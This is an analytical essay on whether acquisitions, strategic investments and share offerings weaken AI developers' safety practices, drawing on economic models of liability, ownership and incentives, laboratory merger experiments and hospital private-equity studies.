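# Do Acquisitions and Strategic Investments Weaken Safety Practices at AI Developers?

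## What kinds of deal are at issue, and what would count as erosion

Training and running large AI models costs more than most AI developers earn from sales. They get the rest of the money from outside, often from larger technology companies that also sell them chips and rent them data centres, and some developers sell themselves outright. These developers also do safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release, publishing reports on what they find, and sometimes holding a model back. This work takes money and time, so a new owner or investor might cut it to release products faster, or might fund more of it than the developer could afford alone. The question is whether such deals weaken or strengthen safety work, and which deal terms make either more likely.

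The deals grew very large in 2026. In September the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a repository of open-source AI models, for $12.93 billion (Daws, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for $12.93B*, 2026). In November Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced that its public share offering had raised about $93.5 billion and that seven technology companies, most of them its suppliers, had bought a further $26.0 billion of stock.

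### Control rights and profit rights

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits (a profit right) and a vote on its affairs (a control right). A board seat and a veto over particular decisions are also control rights. A deal can grant profit rights without control rights, which matters for safety because an investor needs a control right to replace an executive who refuses to release an unfinished model.

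Anthropic's share structure clearly separates profit rights from voting rights. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the classes of stock. The public buys Class A, which can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1% and no profit right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect a majority of the board and also carries no profit right. The trust is a mission lock, a legal device meant to keep a company to a stated purpose whoever owns its shares. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N, which has the same profit rights as Class A but no votes except where the law requires them. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6%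 of the stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Together they own more than a quarter of the company but elect none of its seven directors.

Votes are only part of control, though. Anthropic's suppliers also hold contracts that govern when the company can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that these contracts are not evidence that any supplier has used one to pressure the company. Still, Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. A dispute with a supplier could therefore hurt Anthropic more than losing a shareholder vote.

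### Five kinds of deal

In a full acquisition, the buyer purchases all of the target's shares and gets all the control rights and profits. It can appoint the board and set the budget, and the target's chief executive reports to one of the buyer's executives. How much daily work changes depends on integration, meaning how far the buyer merges the target's staff, management, budgets and products into its own. A developer that keeps its own management may continue to decide when a model is ready. If the buyer moves the developer into a product division, that decision passes to people who have launch dates to meet. The buyer can also leave the developer's management in place at first and integrate it years later, so the date of purchase may be a poor guide to when safety practices changed.

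A merger between companies with the same controlling owner does not change who controls them. When Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX combined with his AI developer xAI, he could already overrule the management of either. Such a merger does put both businesses on one budget, may give managers new bosses, and gives minority shareholders a stake in both businesses in place of a stake in one. These mergers are useful to study because, if safety practices weaken afterwards, a new controlling owner cannot be the cause, though integration or money might be. The SpaceX case is less clear because the company then raised $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*) by going public in June 2026. With two deals so close together, it is hard to attribute a later change to either one.

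Minority strategic investment is the usual way for a large technology company to back an independent developer. The investor buys less than a controlling stake and also has a business interest in the developer, as its cloud supplier, chip supplier, distributor or rival. Its control rights range from a board seat and vetoes to none. The developer's management keeps its reporting lines. The developer's budget grows, but the money often comes with conditions. Zinner reports, for example, that the chip maker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in steps, as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached set milestones. Such terms reward a developer for expanding on schedule, but it takes evidence beyond the terms themselves to show whether this weakens safety.

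In a licence-and-hire deal, a newer arrangement, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. Siegel Singh (2026), in *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don’t Exit*, calls this a "reverse-acquihire", after the older acquihire, in which a company buys another mainly for its people. She dates the trend to 2024 and argues that large companies chose this form to avoid merger review by competition regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission has since announced an investigation. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay the developer Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence, offer jobs to 109 of its staff and invest $1 billion in the remaining company, as Dina reported in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026). Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition", and its three founders are staying.

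Formally, the start-up's control rights do not change hands, but the staff who leave get a new employer, manager and budget, and new rules on what they may publish or object to. The start-up keeps any safety promises it has made but may lack the people to carry them out, and the large company that hired those people never made the promises. The licence fee may not pay for replacements. Poolside, for example, plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027. The remaining business can also lose customers. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, lost OpenAI and its largest client, Google, after its 2025 deal with Meta. Siegel Singh writes that both companies ended their contracts because they feared for their confidential information.

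Finally, a public share offering raises cash and brings in many small owners without putting anyone new above management. The founders may keep or lose control, depending on the charter. At Anthropic they kept it, and the company warned in its filing that Class A shareholders' votes would generally not affect the outcome, Lichtenberg reports. Those shareholders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of staff stock. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. An offering also compels disclosure. The same filing includes a useful warning, unusual in a stock prospectus, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

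### Safety practices and safety culture

Safety practices are what a developer observably does about risk. They have six components:

- staff and computing power for safety work;
- testing before release;
- the power to delay a release, which has to belong to someone who can use it against the wishes of the product team;
- published safety reports;
- incident reporting, to regulators or the public, when something goes wrong;
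- protection for staff who object.

Some observable components of safety practice are still hard for outsiders to check. Anyone can see whether a developer published a safety report, but very few outsiders can tell whether the tests in it were thorough or how much computing power the safety team received. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal from January 2026, recommends giving independent auditors deep, secure access to non-public information, so that users, policymakers, investors and insurers can reliably find out whether the promised safeguards exist. Until auditors have that access, a buyer could cut back the less visible components for some time before anyone outside noticed.

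Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine whether people raise and act on safety problems when no rule forces them to. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from technological disasters, describes culture as "a permitting frame" that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it. Two developers might have the same written rule that any engineer can halt a launch, but engineers might use it at only one of them, while nobody at the other has tried since the last person who did stopped being invited to meetings. A buyer reading the documents before a purchase would see no difference.

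Culture therefore has to be inferred. The nuclear industry has the most developed method, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency sends reviewers to assess the safety culture of individual facilities. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that AI developers might have to pass similar independent assessments. Outsiders who cannot send reviewers could instead score a developer's published safety framework, the document that sets out how it will handle dangerous models. Such a score would measure only the document, so a terse framework would score badly even if the developer had good habits, and a skilled policy writer could earn a developer a good score whatever its habits. A fall in the score after an acquisition would be a reason to ask the staff about it, but weak evidence that the culture had eroded.

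### Erosion and its counterfactual

Erosion means that safety practices are weaker than they would have been without the deal. Comparing them with past practices is easier but often gives the wrong answer. Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff when a larger company buys it and 150 two years later, while similar developers that nobody bought grow from 100 to 200. The deal probably left the developer with about 50 fewer safety staff than it would otherwise have had, which counts as erosion even though the team grew. Conversely, if a developer cuts its safety team after being bought but its rivals all cut theirs more that year, the deal may have helped it keep staff.

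Nobody can watch the same company both with and without a deal. The standard remedy in studies of other industries is difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular design for estimating effects without a true experiment. It compares the change at acquired organisations with the change over the same period at similar organisations that had no new owner. Take an invented example, with medical errors per 1,000 patients:

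| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired hospitals | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Other hospitals | 10 | 11 | +1 |

Errors at the acquired hospitals rose from 10 to 13 per 1,000, so in a simple before-and-after comparison the new owners appear responsible for 3 extra errors. But errors also rose by 1 at hospitals where ownership did not change, perhaps because of a bad flu season or a nursing shortage, so the acquired hospitals would probably have reached 11 anyway. The estimated effect of acquisition is therefore (13 − 10) − (11 − 10) = 2 errors per 1,000.

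The groups do not have to start at the same level. If the other hospitals had gone from 6 to 7, the estimate would still be 2. But the method does assume, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states, that the groups' trends would not have differed without the intervention. Researchers cannot test this directly, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends in the years before the deal. If they did, the assumption is somewhat more plausible.

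Without a comparison group, a researcher has to guess what the trend would have been, and the guess can determine the result. California introduced a set of anti-tobacco measures in 1988, when cigarette sales there were already dropping steeply. One way to estimate their effect is to extend the earlier sales trend past 1988 and credit the measures with any sales below that line. *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes* points out that the line could start in 1977, when the decline first shows, or in the first year of data, and could be straight or curved, and that each choice can give a different effect. The problem is much worse for AI developers. Their staff numbers, products and models can all change substantially within a year or two, with or without a deal, so almost any before-and-after comparison will find a large change that could be attributed to the deal.

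### Selection

Buyers do not pick their targets at random, so acquired organisations may have differed from the others, or been changing differently, before the deal. This is the selection problem. A buyer looking for bargains will find struggling hospitals whose error rates were already rising, and the purchase will look more harmful than it was. Purchases will look harmless if buyers want only well-run hospitals. Difference-in-differences removes differences that stay constant over time, but not differences in how the organisations were already changing.

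A study of American primary care shows how much work it takes to separate the effect of an acquisition from other changes. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) examined practices bought by private equity funds, which buy whole companies, usually with much borrowed money, and aim to sell them within some years. The researchers matched 24,397 patients of doctors in these practices with 121,939 similar patients elsewhere, and checked that hospital use in the two groups had followed the same trend for a year and a half before the purchases. They found no clinically meaningful change in hospital admissions. Preventable admissions appeared to rise in an alternative calculation that did not compare each patient with that patient's own past, but in that version the acquired practices' patients had also become older and sicker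 relative to the comparison group. Someone who ran only that calculation could have mistaken a change in the mix of patients for an effect of the new owners.

At AI developers, the need for money may lead to both deals and weaker safety practices. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 opinion piece, argues that safety testing at the leading developers was drifting towards the norms of big technology companies because the developers had to pay for the next generation of models, "not because the culture has changed". The piece offers no measurements, but if it is right, a shortage of capital pushes a developer both to seek a deal and to ship products sooner, and the developer would have weakened its safety testing even without that particular investor.

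One reply is that the investor's terms may be how the need for money affects the safety team. Both can be true, and which one matters depends on the alternative to which the deal is compared. A developer that turns down one investor might find another, go public, sell itself or run out of money. A founder choosing between two offers needs to know how their terms differ in effect. A regulator deciding whether to block a purchase needs to know what the developer would do if it stayed independent, including whether it could keep paying for safety work. "Without the deal" could mean any of these alternatives, so anyone claiming erosion should specify which one they assume.

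Finding a comparison group is harder still. There are only a handful of leading developers, and statistical methods cannot correct for such a small sample. Many of these developers already have strategic investors, and a deal at one can change conduct at the rest, as happened when customers left Scale AI.

### What other industries can contribute

Hospitals, factories and restaurants change hands often enough for researchers to compare hundreds or thousands of cases. These comparisons can identify the mechanisms by which a new owner alters safety and the conditions under which they operate. They cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect at an AI company, because effect sizes do not carry over even within American health care. Dixit and colleagues note that earlier studies had found worse results for patients after private equity purchases, mostly in nursing homes and hospitals, and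 that these findings may not generalise to doctors' practices. Their own result supports this caution.

The mechanisms apply more readily to AI developers. The same researchers list some that could lower quality, such as staff cuts, turnover and a shift towards more profitable services, and others that could raise it, such as new money for equipment and for managing patients' care. After a deal, an AI developer could lose safety researchers, move computing power from testing to products, or get a larger testing budget than it ever had. An investigator can look for each of these in the record of a particular deal, along with the conditions that made it more or less likely elsewhere, such as heavy debt or quality that customers cannot check. To do that, the investigator needs some explanation of why an owner would cut safety, given that accidents cost owners money too.

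## Why a new owner might change safety effort: economic models and laboratory experiments

Even an owner who cares only about money has a reason to pay for safety work, because an accident can bring lawsuits and drive away customers and staff. Such an owner will add tests as long as an extra million dollars of testing reduces expected losses (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability) by more than a million. A new owner may choose a different amount of testing because it may have more or less to lose from an accident and may give up more or less profit while the tests run. Economists have also studied what happens when nobody can check how much safety the owner is getting, and when staff work carefully because they trust a manager who then leaves.

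### How much an owner can lose

A company cannot pay out more than it has, so any harm beyond that point costs it nothing extra. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects safety. "Judgment proof" is the legal term for someone who cannot pay the damages a court awards. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000.

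In Shavell's model, a party with assets y chooses a level of care x. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that causes harm h. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. But if y is smaller than h, a risk-neutral party that is liable for any harm it causes minimises x + p(x)y instead. Shavell proves that such a party takes no care if its assets are below a certain level, and that above this level its care rises with its assets. It will also take on too many risky projects. An electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would not have to pay for most of the damage.

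Conversely, if a small AI lab is careless because it has little to lose, a rich buyer ought to make it more careful. Shavell discusses the legal version of this remedy, in which courts extend liability from the party that caused the harm to a related party, such as a parent company. He expects this to reduce risk to the extent that the related party has its own assets at stake and can control what the first party does.

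A full acquisition gives the buyer control but does not necessarily put the buyer's assets at risk. The law normally shields shareholders, including parent companies, from a company's debts. The parent's assets are at risk only if a court sets that protection aside or if the parent runs the lab as part of its own business. A minority strategic investor can lose what it invested and may have no control rights, so Shavell's argument gives little reason to expect it to make a developer safer.

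The parent must also have enough assets to pay for the harm an accident might cause. Shavell (2005) finds that a party has the right incentive to take care when its assets match the harm it might do. His model concerns individuals, though he expects many of the conclusions to hold for firms. If an AI accident could be large enough to bankrupt the parent, the parent would also have too little incentive to prevent it.

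### A worked example

Suppose a lab can spend nothing, $10 million or $20 million on safety testing before it releases a model, and the chance of an accident is 10, 4 or 2 per cent respectively. An accident does $1 billion of harm. Each owner chooses the level of spending that minimises its total costs, which are safety spending, profit lost through delay, and expected payment for harm. The numbers are invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars.

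| Owner | Spends 0 | Spends 10 | Spends 20 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone lab that can lose 300 | 0 + 30 = 30 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 10 |
| Parent that would pay the full 1,000 | 0 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 |
| Parent that would pay 1,000 and loses 15 per step of testing | 0 + 0 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 15 + 40 = 65 | 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 | 10 |
| Parent that can lose only 300 and loses 15 per step of testing | 0 + 0 + 30 = 30 | 10 + 15 + 12 = 37 | 20 + 30 + 6 = 56 | 0 |

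The case for acquisition as a safety measure is that a parent that would pay for more of the harm has reason to spend more on testing. The stand-alone lab stops at $10 million because another $10 million of testing would reduce its expected loss by only $6 million. A parent that would pay for all the harm funds the extra testing because it would reduce the parent's expected loss by $20 million.

The parent may also have a search engine or a cloud service waiting for the new model, so testing delays sales there too. If each additional $10 million of testing also costs the parent $15 million in delayed products, raising testing from $10 million to $20 million costs $25 million in total and saves only $20 million. The parent therefore stops at $10 million, the same as the independent lab. If it also keeps the lab in a subsidiary whose limited liability caps the parent's loss at $300 million,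 even the first $10 million of testing costs $25 million in total and saves only $18 million. The parent then spends nothing on testing, so the purchase has reduced safety even though nobody at the parent cares less about accidents than the lab's old owners did.

This result requires both the delay costs and the liability cap. A parent with delay costs but full liability spends $10 million, and so does a parent with the cap but no delay costs, because it faces the same costs and benefits as the stand-alone lab. In this example, folding the lab into the parent's own business therefore has opposing effects on safety spending, because it removes the cap but also ties the lab to the parent's launch dates.

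The example favors the independent lab by assuming that delay costs it nothing. If each step of testing cost that lab more than $8 million in lost sales, it would spend nothing either. A start-up about to run out of money might lose more from a late launch than a technology company with other income, and then the purchase would look much better. Applying the example to a real deal therefore requires knowing whose products testing would delay.

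Whether $10 million is too little for society depends on what customers do during the delay. If they go without something useful, the $15 million is a loss to them as well as to the parent. If they buy from a rival, society loses much less than the parent does, and the parent is testing too little.

Safety spending rises in steps with the amount the owner can lose. With no delay costs, an owner with less than about $167 million at stake spends nothing, one with between $167 million and $500 million spends $10 million, and one with more spends $20 million. Because this example treats care as money, whatever the lab spends on testing is no longer there to lose. Shavell avoids this complication by treating care as effort. Accounting for it here would lower the lab's total cost from $22 million to $21.6 million but would not change its choice.

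All of these owners pay whenever an accident happens, however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they would pay only if they had taken less care than the law requires. If courts required $20 million of testing, the stand-alone lab would do it, because it would then owe nothing for an accident and its total cost would be $20 million, compared with $22 million for doing half as much. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule gets proper care from parties that have too little money for strict liability to make them take it. But the court has to find out how much care a developer took, which is hard for any outsider. The rule also would not get the parent with both delay costs and capped liability to do the testing, because full testing would cost it $50 million and doing none would cost $30 million.

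### Brands and rivals

An accident can cost a large company business as well as any damages a court orders it to pay. Suppose the parent that spends nothing on testing would also lose $200 million of profit on its other products if the lab had an accident. It would then have $500 million at stake. Its expected total cost would be $50 million with no testing, $45 million with $10 million of testing, and $60 million with $20 million of testing. The parent would therefore go back to spending $10 million.

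According to the theory of reputation, a company keeps promises that no court would enforce as long as the future business that depends on trust is worth more than the gain from breaking them. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, describe this theory but doubt that it fully explains why promises are kept, since people also keep them out of honesty. They cite evidence that travellers tip as much as regular customers do, even though a traveller may never come back.

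A valuable brand gives a company a reason to maintain safety only if customers notice when safety falls. They will notice an accident, but not a skipped test that caused no harm. A parent company that fears bad publicity might also test its models more but report fewer incidents.

A purchase can also reduce the number of competitors racing to release the next model. If that halved the parent's cost of delay, from $15 million to $7.5 million a step, a parent with full liability would go back to spending $20 million on testing. Its total cost would then be $55 million, compared with $57.5 million if it spent $10 million on testing. A minority investment doesn't remove a competitor, and it may even keep a developer in the race that would otherwise have dropped out.

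Competition can also protect quality. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) point out that where customers can judge quality and suppliers compete at every level of it, a supplier that lets quality fall has to accept a lower price. They think this is plausible for schools but probably wrong for health care, because patients often cannot tell that a hospital withheld treatment to save money. An AI developer's customers soon notice unreliable answers, but they are less likely to notice that a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the victims of the attack may not be customers. Having fewer rivals is therefore more likely to reduce dangers like this than to reduce ordinary faults. It might also slow safety research, since economic models of mergers and innovation give different predictions about how losing a competitor affects research.

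### Cash, debt and rescue

The stand-alone lab in the example wants to spend $10 million on testing, but it can't if it has only $5 million and nobody will lend to it. A buyer with cash could pay for the testing, even if it cared no more about safety than the lab's founders did. This is probably the simplest reason to expect a deal to improve safety.

A buyer that borrows heavily to pay for the purchase may reduce safety effort. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) shows that in some situations debt makes it harder for a firm to convince customers that it will offer high quality, which lowers the firm's value. In a hypothetical example, cutting tests would save the owners $20 million this year but destroy a reputation worth $50 million in later profits. If the company had no debt, the owners would lose $30 million overall by cutting tests, so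 they would keep testing. If it had so much debt that it faced a 70 per cent chance of bankruptcy whatever it did, after which the lenders would take the business, the owners could expect to collect only $15 million of those later profits, and cutting tests would gain them $5 million. Customers who know about the debt can anticipate this and will pay less for the product from the start.

Maksimovic and Titman find, however, that debt may strengthen a firm's ability to promise quality if its assets would sell for a high price in a liquidation. A developer that owns data centres might therefore respond to debt differently from one that rents them and owns little besides its models and its reputation. Long contracts for computing power may work like debt, because the developer must pay however badly its products sell. Researchers can use records of product recalls to test the link between debt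 and quality.

Generous funding can also reduce the pressure on managers to do good work. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership*, a reply to Hart and colleagues, argues that public managers have weak incentives because they lack control rights, which leads the government to soften their budgets by covering their overspending. Managers of a lab with a rich parent might similarly have little need to save money by cutting testing, but also little reason to worry about testing badly.

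Shavell reaches a related conclusion about a law that requires every party to insure fully against the harm it might do. If insurers can observe how careful each party is and set premiums accordingly, the parties take the right amount of care. If insurers can't, the parties take no care at all, because their premiums are the same either way. A parent company that will always pay for its lab's accidents is in effect the lab's insurer. To keep the lab careful, the parent has to know what the lab's testers are doing, so it needs its own staff who understand the tests.

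### Quality that a contract cannot specify

Much of safety is quality that is hard to observe, though most of the argument so far has treated it as something an owner can buy in known amounts. Hart and colleagues provide the standard model of how owners handle such quality. They ask when a government should run a service such as a prison and when it should hire a private company to do it.

The contract cannot cover everything, so whoever owns the prison decides what it leaves open. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort i into improving quality, which is worth q(i) after any extra running costs. Society would like the manager to maximise

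c(e) − b(e) + q(i) − e − i.

A private contractor who owns the prison can cut costs without asking anyone. To get paid for an improvement, he has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. He therefore maximises

c(e) + ½q(i) − e − i.

The quality loss b(e) no longer appears because the government bears it. A publicly employed manager needs the government's permission for either kind of change and gets at most half of the net gain, with a smaller share if the government can replace the manager and keep his ideas.

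An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that finding a way to employ cheaper guards would take a manager $2 million worth of effort, save $5 million and do $4 million of damage to quality. Society would lose $1 million overall. A private contractor would do it anyway because he keeps the whole $5 million. A public manager would not, because he would get at most half of the $1 million by which the savings exceed the damage. Now suppose the same effort could produce an improvement worth $5 million. The contractor would get $2.5 million, enough to justify the effort. A public manager with a quarter share would get only $1.25 million and would not bother, so the public would lose a worthwhile improvement.

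This is why the model predicts lower costs under private ownership but makes no general prediction about quality. Public ownership does better when the harm from cost cuts is nearly as large as the savings, and either improvements would bring little gain or public managers are hard to replace. Hart and colleagues conclude that maximum-security prisons should stay public as long as limiting guards' use of force matters. They accept private weapons production, largely because a contract can require a weapon to pass well-specified performance tests. The same reasoning would apply to AI models if buyers and regulators had tests that reliably detected dangerous ones.

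The model compares public with private provision, so it should be applied to takeovers with care. When one profit-seeking company buys another, the seller already had an incentive to cut quality that is hard to observe. The prediction that quality will erode fits much better when the seller considered harm it would never have to pay for, as a non-profit might, and the buyer does not. A mission lock that survives the sale should make erosion less likely.

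Hart and colleagues add in a footnote that a manager who must share the reward for an improvement with an owner, as well as with the customer, has less reason to make it. A founder who sells a lab and stays on to run it would be in this position. The effect can reverse if scattered shareholders find the manager hard to replace. A more serious limitation is that the model excludes cost cuts that do more damage than they save in money. Hart and colleagues give the example of a contractor who fails to train prison guards, and say this case would be easy to analyse. It is the important case for AI safety, where skipping a $10 million test could cause $1 billion of harm.

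An owner who sincerely wants quality can also lose it through the way it pays employees. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. An engineer, for example, might spend part of the week preparing a launch and part looking for dangerous behaviour in the model. On a flat salary, she can divide her time as she thinks best. If her manager offers a bonus for launching on time, each hour she spends looking for dangerous behaviour costs her money, and a larger bonus leads her to spend less time on it.

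In earlier theory, employers limit bonuses because bonuses make employees' income risky. That does not easily explain why so many people get only a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer might pay a fixed wage because bonuses would draw effort away from work that nobody measures. This can hold even when the employer has good measures of other output and staff respond strongly to bonuses.

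One way to assess how a deal might affect safety is to look at what the new owner or investor pays people for. Targets for revenue, users or chips installed could draw effort away from safety even if the safety budget stays the same. AMD's staged purchase of Anthropic stock has the same structure, but at the level of a whole company rather than individual employees. A developer could reduce the problem by putting people who get no launch bonus in charge of testing and giving them the power to delay a launch.

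### Promises to staff

Safety researchers often rely on promises that are not in their contracts. A founder might tell them that they can publish bad results, that they will have enough computing power, and that nobody will punish them for objecting to a launch. A researcher who trusts these promises might spend two years learning the faults of one company's models, knowledge that is of little use elsewhere.

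Shleifer and Summers argue that hostile takeovers, which the target's managers oppose, can let shareholders break promises of this kind. Shareholders benefit at first from managers whom staff trust, because staff will then work hard without a detailed contract. They may therefore choose managers who put obligations to staff ahead of profit, and make those managers hard to remove. When some of the promises later become expensive, the managers still want to keep them, but a new owner who never made them can dismiss the managers and break the promises.

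Shleifer and Summers describe a simplified firm with annual sales of $100, of which $70 goes to workers, $20 to materials and $10 to profit. At a 10 per cent cost of capital, the firm is worth $100. If it pays its workers 5 per cent more than it has to, annual profit falls by $3.50 and the firm's value falls by 35 per cent. A buyer who ended the overpayment could afford a large premium for the shares without making the firm any more efficient. Computing power takes up far more of a leading AI developer's budget than of an ordinary firm's, so the equivalent temptation for a developer's buyer would be to take back processors promised to the safety team.

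Breaking a promise can also waste knowledge. In another of their examples, experienced flight attendants at an airline earn $15 an hour. Their work is worth $10 to the airline, and they could earn $5 elsewhere. A new owner could cut their pay to $9 and still offer more than any other employer. But the attendants don't know that their work is worth only $10, so they may hold out for more, fail to reach an agreement and leave. The owner then hires newcomers whose work is worth $5, and everyone loses the value of the attendants' experience. Staff at other firms may also hear what happened and stop relying on their own managers' promises.

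Safety researchers with offers from rival developers have much better alternatives than these flight attendants. An owner therefore has a stronger reason to keep promises to them, and they will leave sooner if it doesn't.

The main objection to using this model for AI is that most AI deals are friendly. Shleifer and Summers confine their claim to hostile takeovers because managers who mean to keep their promises would not agree to a sale that breaks them. They set aside a study of small Michigan companies, where jobs and wages grew after a sale, because those sales were almost certainly friendly. But they suspect that some friendly buyers are less friendly than they look, citing the investor Tisch, who dismissed hundreds of employees at the broadcaster CBS after supposedly rescuing it. The model gives reason to expect erosion if the trusted managers leave, for example two years after the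 purchase, but not if they stay and keep their powers. It is also hard to prove that anyone broke an unwritten promise, since staff may have mistaken a comfortable arrangement for a permanent one.

### Two laboratory experiments

None of these models allows for honest misunderstanding, which Weber and Camerer (2003) created in the laboratory in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*. They gave pairs of students at the California Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University the same 16 pictures of office scenes. In each round, one student, the manager, described eight of the pictures so that the other, the employee, could pick them out in the right order. Each student earned a dollar per round, minus 20 cents per minute of completion time.

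The pairs played 20 rounds and invented private codes. One pair first described a picture in several sentences, mentioning two men in ties, a woman with short blond hair and charts on two screens. By the end, they called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs had quite different names for the same picture. The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth.

The researchers then merged two pairs at a time. Each new team had the manager and employee from one pair and the employee from the other, and it played ten more rounds. The average time jumped to 130 seconds in the first round after the merger. Over the first five rounds it was 111 seconds, up from 52 in the last five before the merger, and it rose in all 11 sessions. Both the original employee and the newcomer slowed down. By the last five rounds the average had fallen to 61 seconds, so most but not all of the slowdown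 had disappeared.

Merged teams might have been slower simply because their managers had two employees instead of one. Weber and Camerer checked this with five groups that had three members from the start, and these were as quick as the pairs. A merged team also employs three people instead of the previous four, so it could take 69 seconds a round and still match the old pairs' labour cost. Merged teams met this more forgiving standard from the sixth round on, so by this measure the merger was harmful at first and beneficial later.

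Most participants expected the merged teams to be faster than they turned out to be. Before the merger, participants had to predict the average time over the ten remaining rounds, and the student left out of the merged team could win up to $10 for a good prediction. The average prediction was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86. Of 43 predictions, 33 were too low, although everyone had the full record of earlier times.

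Afterwards, people blamed each other. Employees from the acquired pair rated their old manager's ability at 6.7 out of 9 and their new manager's at 4.8. In one session, the acquired employee's pair had named a picture after a cupboard, but her new manager kept mentioning coffee mugs. She kept asking whether there was a cupboard in the back, and the manager told her to just look for the mugs.

Safety teams also have private codes. At one developer, "ready for release" might mean that the tests are finished, and at another that somebody has also dealt with the results. After a merger, a manager could misunderstand the phrase and approve a launch that the testers never meant to clear. Optimistic predictions make this more of a problem, because a buyer that expects no confusion won't leave time to sort it out. The experiment measured speed, however, and a team that slows down to avoid mistakes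 has not become less safe. The risk arises when the launch date isn't moved to allow for the slower work.

In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly divided money between themselves and a recipient, either directly or by hiring an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. The researchers suggest that people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish behaviour. Someone who would feel uncomfortable keeping all the money may be willing to rehire an agent who keeps it for them.

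A full acquisition puts a similar distance between the decision and the person who profits from it. The parent's executives set a revenue target and appoint the head of the lab, who then has to decide which tests to drop. The executives never choose to skip a test, and the head of the lab can say that the target came from above. A strategic investor choosing between developers is perhaps even closer to the experiment, since it can put its money into whichever one releases models fastest without asking how. Recipients in the experiment lost a certain and visible sum, whereas dropping a safety test creates a small chance of great harm to people nobody can identify in advance, which may make delegation even easier.

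The main advantage of both experiments is control. Weber and Camerer chose at random which pair would take over the other, so selection cannot explain the slowdown. But the participants were student volunteers, with no profession to answer to and no career to lose. A trained safety engineer might resist pressure that a student would give in to, or might give in more readily to a boss who controls her next promotion. Higher stakes could also make people work harder to understand each other, or make selfishness more profitable. Nobody in either experiment faced a rare disaster, a regulator or a colleague willing to go to the press. Weber and Camerer also stress that a shared code for pictures is only one small part of a culture. Ten rounds of describing pictures cannot show whether a merged safety team would need a month or several years to recover.

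## Hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis clinics after a change of owner

American health care has the largest body of evidence on ownership and safety. Much of a hospital's quality, like much of an AI developer's testing, is hard to observe. But Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, keeps records of the care it pays for, including many of the things that go wrong. Researchers can use these records to follow hospitals, nursing homes and clinics through a change of owner and compare them with those that kept the same owner.

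### Private equity and injuries in hospital

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compares 51 hospitals that private equity funds bought between 2010 and 2017 with 259 others. The study matched each acquired hospital with up to eight of similar size and the same ownership type, teaching status and region. The records cover 662,095 Medicare stays at the acquired hospitals and 4,160,720 at the others, from up to three years before the purchase to up to three years after.

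The main outcome was the number of hospital-acquired conditions, which are harms that Medicare considers preventable, such as falls, severe bedsores, certain infections and surgical objects left inside the body. After the purchases, these conditions rose by 25.4 per cent relative to the comparison hospitals, or by 4.6 per 10,000 stays. The added risk to any one patient was small, at about one extra case for every 2,200 stays, but the hospitals were failing to prevent these harms noticeably more often. Falls rose by 27.3 per cent. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that run into a large vein, rose by 37.7 per cent even though the hospitals placed 16.2 per cent fewer lines.

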